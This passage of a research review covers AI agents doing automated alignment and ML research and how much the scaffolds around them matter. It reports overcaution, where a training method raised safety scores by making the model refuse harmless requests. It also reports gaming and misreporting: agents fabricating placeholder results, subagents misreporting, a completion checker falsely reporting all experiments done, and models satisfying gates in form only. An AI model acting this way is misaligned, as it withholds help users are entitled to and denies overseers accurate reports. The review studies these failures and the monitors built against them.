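where k is the number of behaviours that improved. If three behaviours each improve by 50% and the others do not improve, the score is 15%. If all ten improve by 20%, it is 20%.

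The best accepted methods scored 21.6% on the smaller model and 38.7% on the larger one. Fixing one behaviour rarely made another much worse, and the main conflict was between safety scores and helpfulness. One method for the smaller model scored 48%, more than double the score of the best accepted method, and did better on nine of the ten behaviours. But it made the model refuse harmless requests, so an automated gate rejected it. Refusals contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections on that model.

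Without this gate, hill-climbing would have selected a less helpful model and recorded it as a great success. The gate worked because the team had foreseen that refusing more is the easiest way to look safe, but it could not have caught a side effect that nobody had thought to measure.

### Claude Sonnet 5 and a stronger model

In these experiments, a strong model was improving weaker ones. AI companies may eventually want a current model to align its more capable successor instead. As an early trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had had some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet 5 scores slightly lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (156 points to 158).

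The agent had less freedom than in the main study. It could create training data but could not propose new training methods, which kept each attempt quick and cheap. It had to reduce all ten failures at once. Gates rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse, caused more refusals of harmless requests, or made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This shows that a model can produce useful alignment training for a slightly stronger model even when people restrict what it may change.

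The two percentages are less comparable than they look, because Petri was an independent test in the main study but here supplied the score that the agent was trying to raise. Chen and colleagues report no test on an evaluation that the agent had not optimised for. The released model's training also had to cover much more than these ten failures, so Anthropic's statement that the solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure is a poor guide to how much of that procedure it could replace. The team did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a company might well do next.

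### What the loop itself contributes

The team removed parts of the loop to see which ones mattered, using sycophancy as the test case. After 150 methods, the best scores were:

| Version of the loop | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 23.3% |
| No forum or shared scores | 17.1% |
| No internet and no literature survey | 20.7% |
| No internet, but a survey prepared in advance | 29.4% |

The forum and the survey seem useful, but each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues say repeated runs of the same version differ by more than the gaps in this table. Agents without internet access beat the complete version, which is more likely to be luck than a benefit of working offline.

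Restricting the methods had a larger effect. Agents that could use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, closed 4.5% of the gap, even though they could build whatever data they liked. With only public datasets, they closed 6%. When the team also allowed a technique that trains the model towards the predictions of a frozen copy of itself, the figure rose to 18.7%. Agents with no such restrictions reached 26.4% over the full run. These are single runs too, but the difference between 4.5% and 26.4% is less likely to be chance. It suggests that freedom to choose the training method can matter a great deal, at least on this problem. Sonnet 5 did well without that freedom, but it was working on a very different model, measured by a different score.

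Chen and colleagues did not compare agents with and without the loop, so their study shows that agents can do useful research inside a fixed outer structure, but not whether that structure helped or hurt them. This does not contradict Wen and colleagues' experience that a fixed workflow held agents back, because the April workflow broke the research into more prescribed stages, while the August loop leaves most of the scientific choices to the agent.

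The August loop sent every approved idea straight to full training, which probably wasted less time because the experiments were short. Full training took about half an hour, and evaluation took up to half an hour more. For a one-hour experiment, a ten-minute preliminary test saves time on average only if the idea has more than a 17% chance of resting on a false assumption. For the three-hour experiment in the earlier example, the threshold was about 6%. The same loop could therefore do worse on research where each experiment takes days.

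A fair test of the loop would give two groups of agents the same model, survey, forum, computing budget and number of scored attempts. One group would follow the rounds, while the other would decide for itself when to read, experiment and submit. Both would need the code monitors and the capability check. Otherwise, the agents without the loop might score higher only because they could train on banned data or sacrifice the model's other abilities.

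## Do stronger models still need a prescribed workflow?

The August study left open whether a fixed loop helps or hurts an agent. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) came closer to an answer, though for machine-learning engineering rather than alignment. It compared a plain agent with more elaborate scaffolds, using the same models, hardware and time limits. The most prescriptive scaffold, a tree search, helped the weakest model and held back the stronger ones. Other studies seem to disagree about how much scaffolds matter, largely because they compared different things.

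### A plain agent against a tree search

The main test used 30 tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle competitions. In each task, the system gets a dataset and has 24 hours on one GPU to train a model and submit predictions. Brilliantov and colleagues report how often a submission would have won a medal, and its percentile (the share of human entries it beats).

The tree search, MLEvolve, is a workflow similar to the search inside the template-free AI Scientist. A program keeps a tree of complete training scripts, uses a formula to choose which one to extend, and prompts the model to draft, improve, debug or merge scripts, which only the program can run. After the halfway point, the program gradually shifts from exploring to refining its best scripts.

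The plain agent, Malena, is one long session in OpenCode, an open-source coding tool. The model can read and write files, run commands, and use a few tools for registering submissions, managing long jobs, and checking the time and hardware. If the model stops early, the software reports how much time is left and prompts it to continue. Otherwise, the model decides the order of the work.

| Base model | Percentile, plain agent | Percentile, tree search | Medals, plain agent | Medals, tree search |
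|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4 | 42.9 | 17.8% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58.5 | 42.5 | 44.4% | 26.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 69.7 | 54.3 | 62.5% | 39.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.8 | 63.9 | 60.0% | 50.0% |

With Gemma, the weakest model, the tree search beat the plain agent by 10.5 percentile points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 14.7), though its lead in medals could be due to chance. With each of the other models, the plain agent was clearly better on both measures.

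These results support the idea that a prescribed workflow loses value as models improve, but the decline is not smooth. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 16 points lower with the tree search and GLM 5.2 scored 15 points lower, but Kimi K3 scored only 9 points lower. Only one model did better with the tree search, so it is also unclear how capable a model has to be before the tree search starts to lower its score.

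The tree search struggled partly because it often chose the wrong final answer. With Kimi K3, it produced at least one medal-winning submission in 63.3% of runs, close to the plain agent's 65.6%, but it chose a medal-winning submission as its final answer in only 50% of runs. The program picks the script with the best reported validation score, but scripts may measure that score differently. In a related test, Brilliantov's team gave separate attempts a shared starting point with one validation method. The gap between the best submission and the chosen one narrowed from 5.4 to 2.0 percentile points, but the best submissions also got worse.

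The team also tested three newer scaffolds, which give models tools and some organisation. None was significantly better than Malena with any model. Arbor, in which one agent maintains a tree of research ideas and others test them, came closest. It tied with Malena on medals when using Kimi K3 and had a small lead, possibly due to chance, when using DeepSeek V4 Flash.

On NatureBench, a system has to beat the best published result from a recent paper in a Nature-family journal. With eight hours per task and Kimi K3, Malena succeeded in 26.7% of runs and MLEvolve in 11.7%. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, which counts the best result in a run, because Malena typically requested 16 scores per run and MLEvolve 8.

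Brilliantov and colleagues built Malena themselves, so they may have tuned it better than its rivals. To reduce this risk, they fixed bugs in the other systems and tried alternative settings. On ten tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, MLEvolve won no medals when the model reasoned at maximum effort, but won them in 25% of runs at medium effort. The longer reasoning left time for only about 19 scripts per run instead of 63. The team used medium effort in the main comparison.

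### Search rules, a clock and interruptions

The team built a scaffold in stages, mostly with GLM 5.2, to find out which parts matter. The largest gain came from giving the model access to files and a command line, which let it run its own code and see the results. Once the model had these, the rule for choosing what to try next made little difference.

One version used a standard rule for balancing exploration and refinement. A program calculated a priority for every earlier solution, then started a new agent session to extend the one with the highest:

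priority = r + 0.75 × √(ln(N + 1) / (k + 1))

Here r is the solution's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, based on the best score it or any of its descendants has reached. N is the number of solutions so far, and k is how many times the search has extended the solution. Suppose there are six solutions. The best one has r = 1 and three extensions, so its priority is 1.52. A middling one with r = 0.6 and no extensions has a priority of 1.65, so the program extends that one next.

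Other versions always extended the latest solution, always extended the best one, or started from scratch each time. After 24 hours, the differences between the four rules were too small to distinguish from chance. Malena, which had no such rule, won medals in 59.4% of runs on this slightly different set of tasks. That was 6.6 percentage points more than the version with the priority rule (confidence interval 0.4 to 12.9), but its lead in percentile could be due to chance.

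Freedom may not explain all of this lead. When the team removed the tools for checking the time and managing jobs, Malena's medal rate fell to 50.6%, slightly below the priority rule's. So a strong agent seems to search at least as well as a simple rule, provided it knows how much time it has left.

Some additions intended to help made results worse. Four automatic messages about elapsed time, spread over the day, lowered the medal rate to 48.9%. On 14 of the harder tasks, three copies of Malena sharing a machine won medals in 52.4% of runs when they worked separately and 33.3% when they could message one another. A single copy won medals in 55.7%. Anthropic's agents, by contrast, seemed to benefit from their shared forum. This may be because they could read it as part of their normal work, whereas messages between copies of Malena arrived unrequested.

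### What post-training may have absorbed

Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that post-training now supplies much of what scaffolds used to add. Developers post-train a model for particular uses after it has learned from a large body of text. Training on coding tasks at this stage could teach a model to run its code, respond to errors, keep track of what it has tried and decide when to change course. A weaker model would still need a program to do some of this.

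The records of Malena's runs fit this explanation. With GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, the agent typically built one working pipeline and spent the rest of the run testing changes to it, reusing its saved models and code. Early on, it tried techniques from every part of the pipeline. Later it concentrated on improving its score, for example by combining several models, while still trying some uncommon techniques. MLEvolve's mix of techniques barely changed after the first tenth of a run. The final versions of DeepSeek V4 also gained more from command-line access than the preview versions did.

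These results don't isolate the effect of post-training, because Gemma is also a small model with a context window of 256,000 tokens, compared with a million for GLM 5.2, so it may lose important details during a 24-hour session. The tree search avoids that problem by using many short calls. When the team limited GLM 5.2 to 64,000 tokens, its medal rate on ten tasks fell from 57.5% to 50%, a drop that could be due to chance. A direct test would run one model with and without the tree search, both before and after training on agent tasks.

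### Short research tasks with a minimal scaffold

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, tested agents on 82 small tasks of the kind a research intern might do. The best result came from Claude Opus 4.7 in Mini-SWE-Agent, a scaffold that Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, describe as roughly 100 lines of code around a single tool, a command line. This combination solved 68.3% of the tasks, compared with 64.6% for Hermes Agent and 62.2% for Claude Code, both of which have many more features. With MiniMax-M2.7, a weaker model, all three scaffolds scored between 56% and 58%.

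Wang and colleagues infer that elaborate scaffolds can make strong models perform worse. Their evidence is weak, since the first- and last-place scaffolds were only five tasks apart with Opus 4.7. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Hermes Agent did best. All three scaffolds are open-ended agents, so the comparison does not include a prescribed workflow. Almost every task took less than ten minutes, which leaves little for a search procedure to improve.

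The scaffold with the best average was not the best on every task. One task was to review a paper with fabricated data, in which the last digits of the results were all identical. Only Claude Code with Opus 4.7 noticed this, while most of the other combinations found only smaller problems.

### Rules that an agent has to follow

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which structure did seem to help a strong model. Agents chose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. A program trained the image model on each selection and returned its average score on eight benchmarks. That score was 28.8 before this training and 37.1 after training on the whole pool.

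The team gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten rounds per session under five sets of instructions, from an open request to binding rules:

| Instructions | Mean score | Best session | Rounds that tried a new kind of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% |
| Optional list of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% |
| Optional summaries of research papers | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% |
| Must give evidence and a hypothesis each round | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% |
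| Must adapt a published method each round | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% |

Even under the strictest rules, the agent chose which method to adapt and wrote the code itself, so none of the five is a fully scripted pipeline.

With the open request, the agent mostly adjusted how many examples came from each source. The optional guidance led it to mention more ideas in its plans, but it still tended to run the easiest experiments. The rule about published methods changed what it tried, because it had to move between categories of method and the instructions ruled out a list of overused tricks. In the best session under this rule, the agent selected examples on which the model made large errors, then removed the most extreme ones because they were probably noise. This closed 73% of the gap between no training and training on the whole pool, compared with 63% for the best session with the open request.

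The average gain was only 0.3 points, and sessions under this rule ranged from 32.6 to 34.9. With so few sessions, the rule may have no reliable effect on the average. Changing the model could matter as much, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 34.2 with an open request. But the order was the same when the team used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, which scored 34.3 with the published-method rule, 33.5 with the open request and 33.0 with the evidence rule.

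The evidence rule made the research look more careful, raising the share of rounds with a concrete justification from 57% to 91%, but the average score fell. The rule also required each change to be minimal, which may have kept the agent close to what it had already tried.

The published-method rule may help by pushing a strong model away from familiar ideas, like the vague starting directions in Anthropic's April study. The benefit may depend on how many rounds the agent gets. When Kang's team allowed up to 50 rounds, the average score with an open request kept rising, while the published-method rule produced its best result within the first ten.

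### Why estimates of the scaffold's importance differ

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* draws on more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. It attributes 41.4% of the explained variance in success to the model's reasoning ability and only 1.5% to the scaffold. In the GAIA comparison, by contrast, Starace found a gap of up to 28 points between scaffolds running the same model.

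The 1.5% figure comes from a comparison of two kinds of agent loop. In one, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text. In the other, it makes tool calls in a structured format that software can read directly. The figure suggests that the format of tool calls matters little. Because the model chooses every step in both loops, the comparison doesn't test how a prescribed workflow would perform against an agent.

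A share of variance also depends on how different the models and scaffolds are. In an invented example, a researcher tests two models whose scores differ by 40 points, each in two scaffolds that differ by 4. The scaffold's share of the variance is

2² / (20² + 2²) ≈ 1%

If the two models stay the same but the scaffolds differ by 28 points, the scaffolds' share rises to 33%. The 25,000 runs used very similar scaffolds and quite different models, from GPT-4o of 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 of late 2025, so a small share for the scaffold is unsurprising.

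Starace's structured scaffolds prescribed some steps. One has the model write a complete plan without using tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt. The other divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that can call for revisions. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the plain loop and 84% with the three-role scaffold, a gap of 28 points. These figures exclude attempts affected by a software fault on the provider's side. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points.

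Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. Within the Claude family, this was true of the easier tasks, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder tasks, the gap stayed large, at 26, 22 and 28 points respectively. A better model may therefore need less structure on easier tasks but still benefit from it near the limit of its ability.

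Differences in set-up may explain why this seems to conflict with Brilliantov and colleagues' results. Starace's plain loop had different tools from the structured scaffolds, and tools made the largest difference in Brilliantov's tests. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so a separate planning step gave them a chance to reason that the plain loop did not. Brilliantov's team ran almost everything at maximum reasoning effort. A model that can plan in its own reasoning probably gains less from a scaffold that makes it plan, though Starace did not test this.

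Structure did not always help the weaker models either. With the scaffold that plans first, Haiku solved only 22.6% of the easier tasks, 23 points below its best result. That scaffold relies on the model to write a good plan. MLEvolve depends less on the model because a program chooses which script to work on, and this may be why it helped Gemma.

### Ignored evidence and borrowed steps

The study of 25,000 runs also used a sample of detailed records to examine how agents reached their answers. Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the sampled runs, never revised their beliefs in 71%, and changed their minds because a result contradicted them in only 26%. A Claude model labelled the records, and its labels agreed closely with those of human experts on 25 of them. The models tested are now old, so newer ones may do better.

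*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* concludes that scaffolds alone cannot fix this lack of scientific reasoning. To see how much help agents needed, the researchers started some runs partway through an earlier attempt, with its actions and results already in place. For routine work, such as training a model to predict a material's properties, one or two steps from a successful attempt were enough to improve results. Steps from failed attempts made little difference.

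Agents were much harder to help on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. When they had to identify a molecule from its spectra or unknown ions in a solution, they improved only if they received all but the last step or two of a successful attempt. They were also unreliable, with less than a 10% chance of succeeding in all of four separate runs.

Routine tasks are also the easiest to write a workflow for, because the right order of steps is known in advance. A researcher identifying an unknown substance chooses each test based on the last result, so fixed first steps are less useful. A workflow could instead require the agent to compare every new result with its current hypothesis. The experiment did not test such a rule, so its evidence does not fully support its conclusion about scaffolds. Kang and colleagues' evidence rule is similar, and its lower scores suggest that requiring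 an agent to cite evidence does not ensure that it uses the evidence well.

### What a workflow adds at different levels of ability

A good workflow can give a weak model a substantial fraction of the gain from upgrading to a better one. In Brilliantov's main test, the tree search raised Gemma's score by 10.5 percentile points. Replacing Gemma with DeepSeek V4 Flash in the plain agent raised the score by 26.2 points, so the gain from the tree search was about 40% as large. A team that uses a weaker model for safety or cost reasons could recover some of the lost usefulness with a good workflow, but probably not most of it.

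The same workflow made the stronger models less useful. Anthropic's development logs are evidence of the same effect in alignment research. This is probably because these workflows prescribe choices that the models can now make better themselves, such as when to debug and which idea to pursue.

Other kinds of structure may stay useful for longer. Strong models still try too narrow a range of methods, and a rule that makes an agent try unfamiliar ones corrects this. A code monitor prevents cheating that a more capable agent might hide better. Developers can find out which parts are still useful by removing them one at a time whenever they change the base model.

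The plain agent's advantage may also depend on the kind of task. In machine-learning engineering, an agent can set aside some of its training data to measure whether a change has helped, so it can abandon a bad idea on its own. An agent that cannot measure its progress may use the same freedom to move from one bad idea to another.

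## Agents on research questions that have no automatic score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that no program could score, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer each. The agents handled the engineering almost entirely by themselves, but experts rejected both resulting papers.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

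The team took the questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. Neither was public yet, so the agents could not look up the findings.

One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about alignment. They asked whether people can break a model's persona into traits, then measure and control each trait by changing the model's weights. Personas matter for safety partly because they affect how readily a model hacks its rewards. The agent had to supply a method, evidence on whether the traits are independent, and a test on a behaviour it had not trained for.

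The other question concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples it has seen. The agent had to design a method that detects these drops without access to the correct answers and isn't triggered by harmless changes in the data.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. They could rent GPUs, search the web, delegate work to subagents and spend up to $3,000 on model calls. They chose their own steps, subject to a few rules, such as those on exploration time and paper length. The team stepped in to work around a software bug, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for more readable drafts.

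An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version on the NeurIPS review form:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kapoor and Narayanan, who led the study, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon automate its own development, and that this could influence their research. But the scores are so low that a modest bias would not change the verdict on either paper. Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at such work.

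### What the agents did well

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents reported poor results honestly. In the personas run, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the comparison overturned the agent's main claim. Subagents misreported results five times across the runs, but the main agent caught every case. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the logs.

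The agent found that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful answers can make a model misbehave in many other situations. The personas grader found this minor result interesting.

### Five recurring failures

The agents had poor judgement about how much evidence a publishable claim needs. For the personas paper, the agent picked five traits by hand, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", and measured them mainly by counting typical words. In the TabPFN run, the agent tried six statistics from the model's internals and concluded that the internals offered no advantage. The grader called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

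The agents also changed little in response to criticism. A subagent reviewed the drafts as a conference referee would and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. The last self-review of the personas paper criticized a "40-line hedged block" in which the agent argued with imaginary reviewers. The subagent identified many of the faults the graders later found, but it listed them among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

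The agents also did not start over. The TabPFN agent tested and dropped six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but spent them on a paper about why such alarms do not work. The agent could not finish the task without writing a paper, which may have encouraged this choice.

Both agents managed their resources badly, leaving more than half of the $3,000 unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

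Finally, the agents lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. The team had also bought a review for each agent, but only one agent used it.

To test whether OpenClaw caused the failures, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent did better in one respect, testing its ideas on a real dataset whose contents had shifted. But it spent most of its $3,000 budget on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for the paper, and the whole budget was gone in just over two days. It also ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. A fault in one scaffold therefore cannot explain most of the failures, though both scaffolds left the major decisions to the model.

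### Claude Fable 5's attempt to repair the scaffold

The team had also tried to fix these problems before the main runs. In two pilot runs, Opus 4.8 had worked without extended reasoning and produced even weaker papers. The team gave Claude Fable 5 the pilot results, the full logs and OpenClaw's documentation, and asked it to edit the scaffold to prevent the same failures.

Like the research agents, Fable 5 drew broad conclusions from too little evidence. It made sweeping changes in response to single incidents and added and removed rules without a clear pattern. Kirgis and colleagues judged that none of the changes addressed the fundamental problems.

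Fable 5 had no way to measure whether an edit had helped, which was probably part of the difficulty. One trial of the scaffold takes days, and an expert then has to read the paper. AIDE², a system from the company Weco that also edits a research scaffold, tests each change on benchmarks and keeps those that score better. Anthropic had also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the team could not use it as the research agent. These limits may have weakened its repairs too, so the attempt is poor evidence about what an unrestricted model could do with a scaffold.

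### MLR-Bench, stage by stage and as a whole

The two case studies show failures in detail but are narrow in scope. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) contains 201 research topics from workshops at three leading machine-learning conferences. Its MLR-Agent is a workflow with four stages: idea, proposal, experiments and paper. A coding agent, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decides how to carry out the experiment stage.

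The benchmark tests each stage separately, using work from the previous stage as input, and also tests the whole process from topic to paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade the work against written criteria. The tests that involve experiments use ten topics, most of them about trustworthy AI.

| What the judges graded | Topics | Average overall score out of 10, by model |
|---|---|---|
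| Ideas | 201 | 7.7 to 8.1 |
| Proposals | 201 | 7.5 to 8.2 |
| Papers written from supplied results | 10 | 5.9 to 6.6 |
| Papers from the whole process | 10 | 3.8 to 4.7 |

The criteria differ between stages, so the scores are only roughly comparable. But the whole process clearly did much worse than its early stages, mainly because of the experiments. In eight of ten tasks, Claude Code reported results based on invented or placeholder data. The often-repeated figure that 80% of agent runs produce fabricated or invalid results comes from these ten runs of one early-2025 model.

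Chen, Xiong and colleagues traced the problem through the logs and found that when code crashed or a dependency was missing, the agent often made up plausible numbers and carried on, even when instructed not to. Testing the stages separately helped them locate the fault, which a single score for the final paper would not have revealed.

The model judges' scores are less reliable than the finding about fabrication. Ten experts also reviewed the papers, and their scores differed from the models' scores about as much as from one another's. But the two model judges disagreed about which system was better. Gemini gave the template-free AI Scientist 5.0 and MLR-Agent 2.2, while Claude gave them 3.5 and 5.7. This disagreement isn't visible in the average scores, which were 4.25 for AI Scientist and 3.95 for MLR-Agent.

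### Results from newer models

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine agents on research problems proposed by scientists who had mostly worked at US national laboratories. Each scientist suggested follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. The agents attempted 15 of these problems, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. About half of the 15 had no single measure to optimise. The agents had no time limit, and the software restarted them up to five times to check and improve their work.

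| Agent's base model | Papers passing every integrity check | Share of the scientists' criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 84% |

None of the 135 papers met every condition. That standard is strict, since 128 of them failed partly because a required file or record was missing or inadequate. If a paper needs to meet only 90% of the conditions for scientific success, four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers pass.

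Honest reporting improved a great deal from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 and from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The Claude models all used one scaffold and the GPT models another, so the gains within each family come from the models. The exact pass rates are less certain because GPT-6 Astra was also the judge. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) regraded 30 of the papers with another company's model, which passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had but ranked the model developers in the same order.

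Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numbers from the papers by hand. About four fifths of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Invented numbers were less common. A paper can fail the integrity check through careless reporting, so Opus 4.8's zero passes are compatible with the honesty that Kirgis's team saw in the same model.

Agents still check their own work poorly and often fail to backtrack. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found that agents accepted their own work too easily in 58 and failed to go back and fix a known shortfall in 34. For example, Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a completion checker based on that schedule. The checker reported that all 41 experiments were done. Longer runs by the same agent were no better than shorter ones, so extra time alone is unlikely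 to help.

### Which remedy fits which failure

No study has tried a fixed step, a human checkpoint and a better model against each of these failures. Most of the matches below are therefore inferences:

| Failure | Remedy that seems to fit best | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Results from experiments that never ran | A fixed step that reruns the code and blocks placeholder data, plus a better model | Partly tested |
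| Real numbers from the wrong run | A program that traces each number to its source | Tested for detection only |
| Conclusions from small or hand-picked data | A required replication on data the agent did not choose | Inference |
| Caveats in place of a new approach | A human checkpoint before the agent narrows its question | Inference |
| No fresh start after a dead end | A rule that starts a new agent without the old history | Inference |
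| Unspent or exhausted budget | Separate budgets for exploring, testing and writing, enforced by software | Inference |
| Forgotten instructions | Automatic checks of length, format and required reviews | Inference |

The best evidence for fixed steps concerns fabrication. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) describes a ten-stage workflow that records every hypothesis and result in a shared file. After each experiment, a detector checks for mock data and hard-coded results and sends suspect code back for repair. On MLR-Bench's ten topics, with three Claude models from late 2025 and early 2026, 27 of the workflow's 30 papers rested on real data, compared with 17 for the template-free AI Scientist and 11 for MLR-Agent with the same models. The other papers did not necessarily fabricate anything, because some openly used synthetic data.

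YouRA had different tools and budgets from the systems it was compared with, and Woo and colleagues did not test the detector separately. They removed four other parts of the system one at a time. On average, each removal lowered the score by 1.4 points out of 10 with Sonnet 4.5, but only 0.6 with the newer Sonnet 4.6. This suggests that better models need this structure less, though the difference could be chance because the test covered only ten topics.

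Having a different model rerun the study is another promising step. In Fujimura (2026), *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, a model from one company did the research, and a model from another company reran each study from its records. The second model found problems of interpretation in all five first drafts, and the first model then fixed them. AI reviewers judged the final papers to be at or near workshop standard, but no human graded them, and every run included the rerun, so its effect can't be isolated.

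A program that traces reported numbers only by searching the files for each value accepts around nine in ten misattributed numbers. The checker built by Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tests whether the surrounding text matches the source. It was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it certified fewer than a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also sound. It can reduce how much a person has to check, but it cannot replace that person. *ScientistOne (2026)* recommends linking each claim to its evidence when the system makes the claim, because reconstructing the links afterwards works less well.

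Requiring replication could have helped the TabPFN agent. Its alarm scored 0.76 on artificial shifts in the data and 0.60 on real ones (0.5 is chance), but the agent tested real shifts only near the end. If the agent had been required to run that test before settling on a method, it would have found the weakness while it still had time to respond. Requiring replication could also keep agents from dropping good ideas. If a small experiment misses a real effect half the time, requiring two independent failures before dropping an idea cuts the risk of wrongly dropping it from 50% to 25%.

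Fixed steps fail when a model can waive them or satisfy them in form only. Kirgis's team barred the agents from writing for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The personas agent still ended its exploration after five hours. *Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes a model that could not get a manuscript frozen and instead saved it again, labeled as frozen. Another gate required a numerical threshold for a historical question that had none, and the model made one up. A program can require a replication, but it cannot easily tell whether the replication is a serious test.

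A human checkpoint seems most useful for that judgement. In the TabPFN run, the best time for one was probably around hour fourteen, when the agent had dropped its last approach and was about to turn the project into a negative result. An expert could have pointed out then that six failed statistics prove little. An hour of that expert's time at $150 would have added 5% to the $3,000 budget. Approval at the end would have come too late, and approval after every experiment would have cost far more. However, human feedback in Agent Laboratory barely changed the significance of its papers, which is some evidence against expecting too much from a checkpoint.

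A better model may eventually make that checkpoint unnecessary, but so far the evidence of improvement is stronger for honest reporting than for research judgement. More reasoning improved Opus 4.8's writing and literature review, but it still committed early to weak ideas. GPT-6 Astra meets far more of the scientists' criteria than Opus 4.8, but nobody has yet given it the personas question and asked the original authors to grade the answer.

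## The argument for structure designed by humans

The experts who graded the personas and TabPFN papers could see what was wrong with them, but other alignment work may contain mistakes that no reviewer notices. Some researchers conclude that people should therefore design more of the research process themselves. Their arguments are good reasons to split work into parts that people can check and to limit what an agent may do, but weaker reasons to fix the order of the steps.

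### Supervising the process

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives an early version of the argument. Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, contrasts two ways of building AI systems. In a process-based system, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning in each one. In an outcome-based system, developers train all the parts together to produce good final results.

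Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. A developer could train a network to answer such questions directly, in ways that users rate highly. A process-based system might instead clarify the question, search for studies, discard any that were not randomised trials on similar people, and summarise the rest. A user who cannot judge the final answer can still check whether the system was right to discard a particular study.

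Ought gives two reasons to prefer supervising the process. One is that some tasks, such as long-range forecasting, AI policy and alignment research, provide no outcomes to learn from or provide them decades too late. Engineers had a similar problem with the James Webb Space Telescope, and trusted it because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. The other is that a capable system will eventually game any outcome measure, as Anthropic's agents did in April 2026. Ought calls process supervision "safety by construction" because people would have reason to trust each part before seeing any results.

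A workflow is not necessarily process-based. Agent Laboratory follows fixed subtasks, but its report-writing module revises each draft to raise a model reviewer's score, so that subtask optimises an outcome. An agent could also be process-based, since Ought allows a system to break down tasks itself during the run if each piece makes sense on its own. Anthropic's August loop combines process-based and outcome-based approaches, since monitors approve each method but the agents still make repeated changes to raise a score.

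Ought admits that outcome-based systems have historically won out over process-based ones. Early vision and language systems had more human-designed structure, and systems trained end to end replaced them. This happened because developers of modular systems are constantly tempted to train the modules together, which can almost always improve an overall measure but leaves nobody able to interpret the modules separately. Ought hoped that advanced process-based systems would reject such changes to themselves. A commenter on the post doubted that anyone running a deployed system would keep refusing these changes under pressure to improve results.

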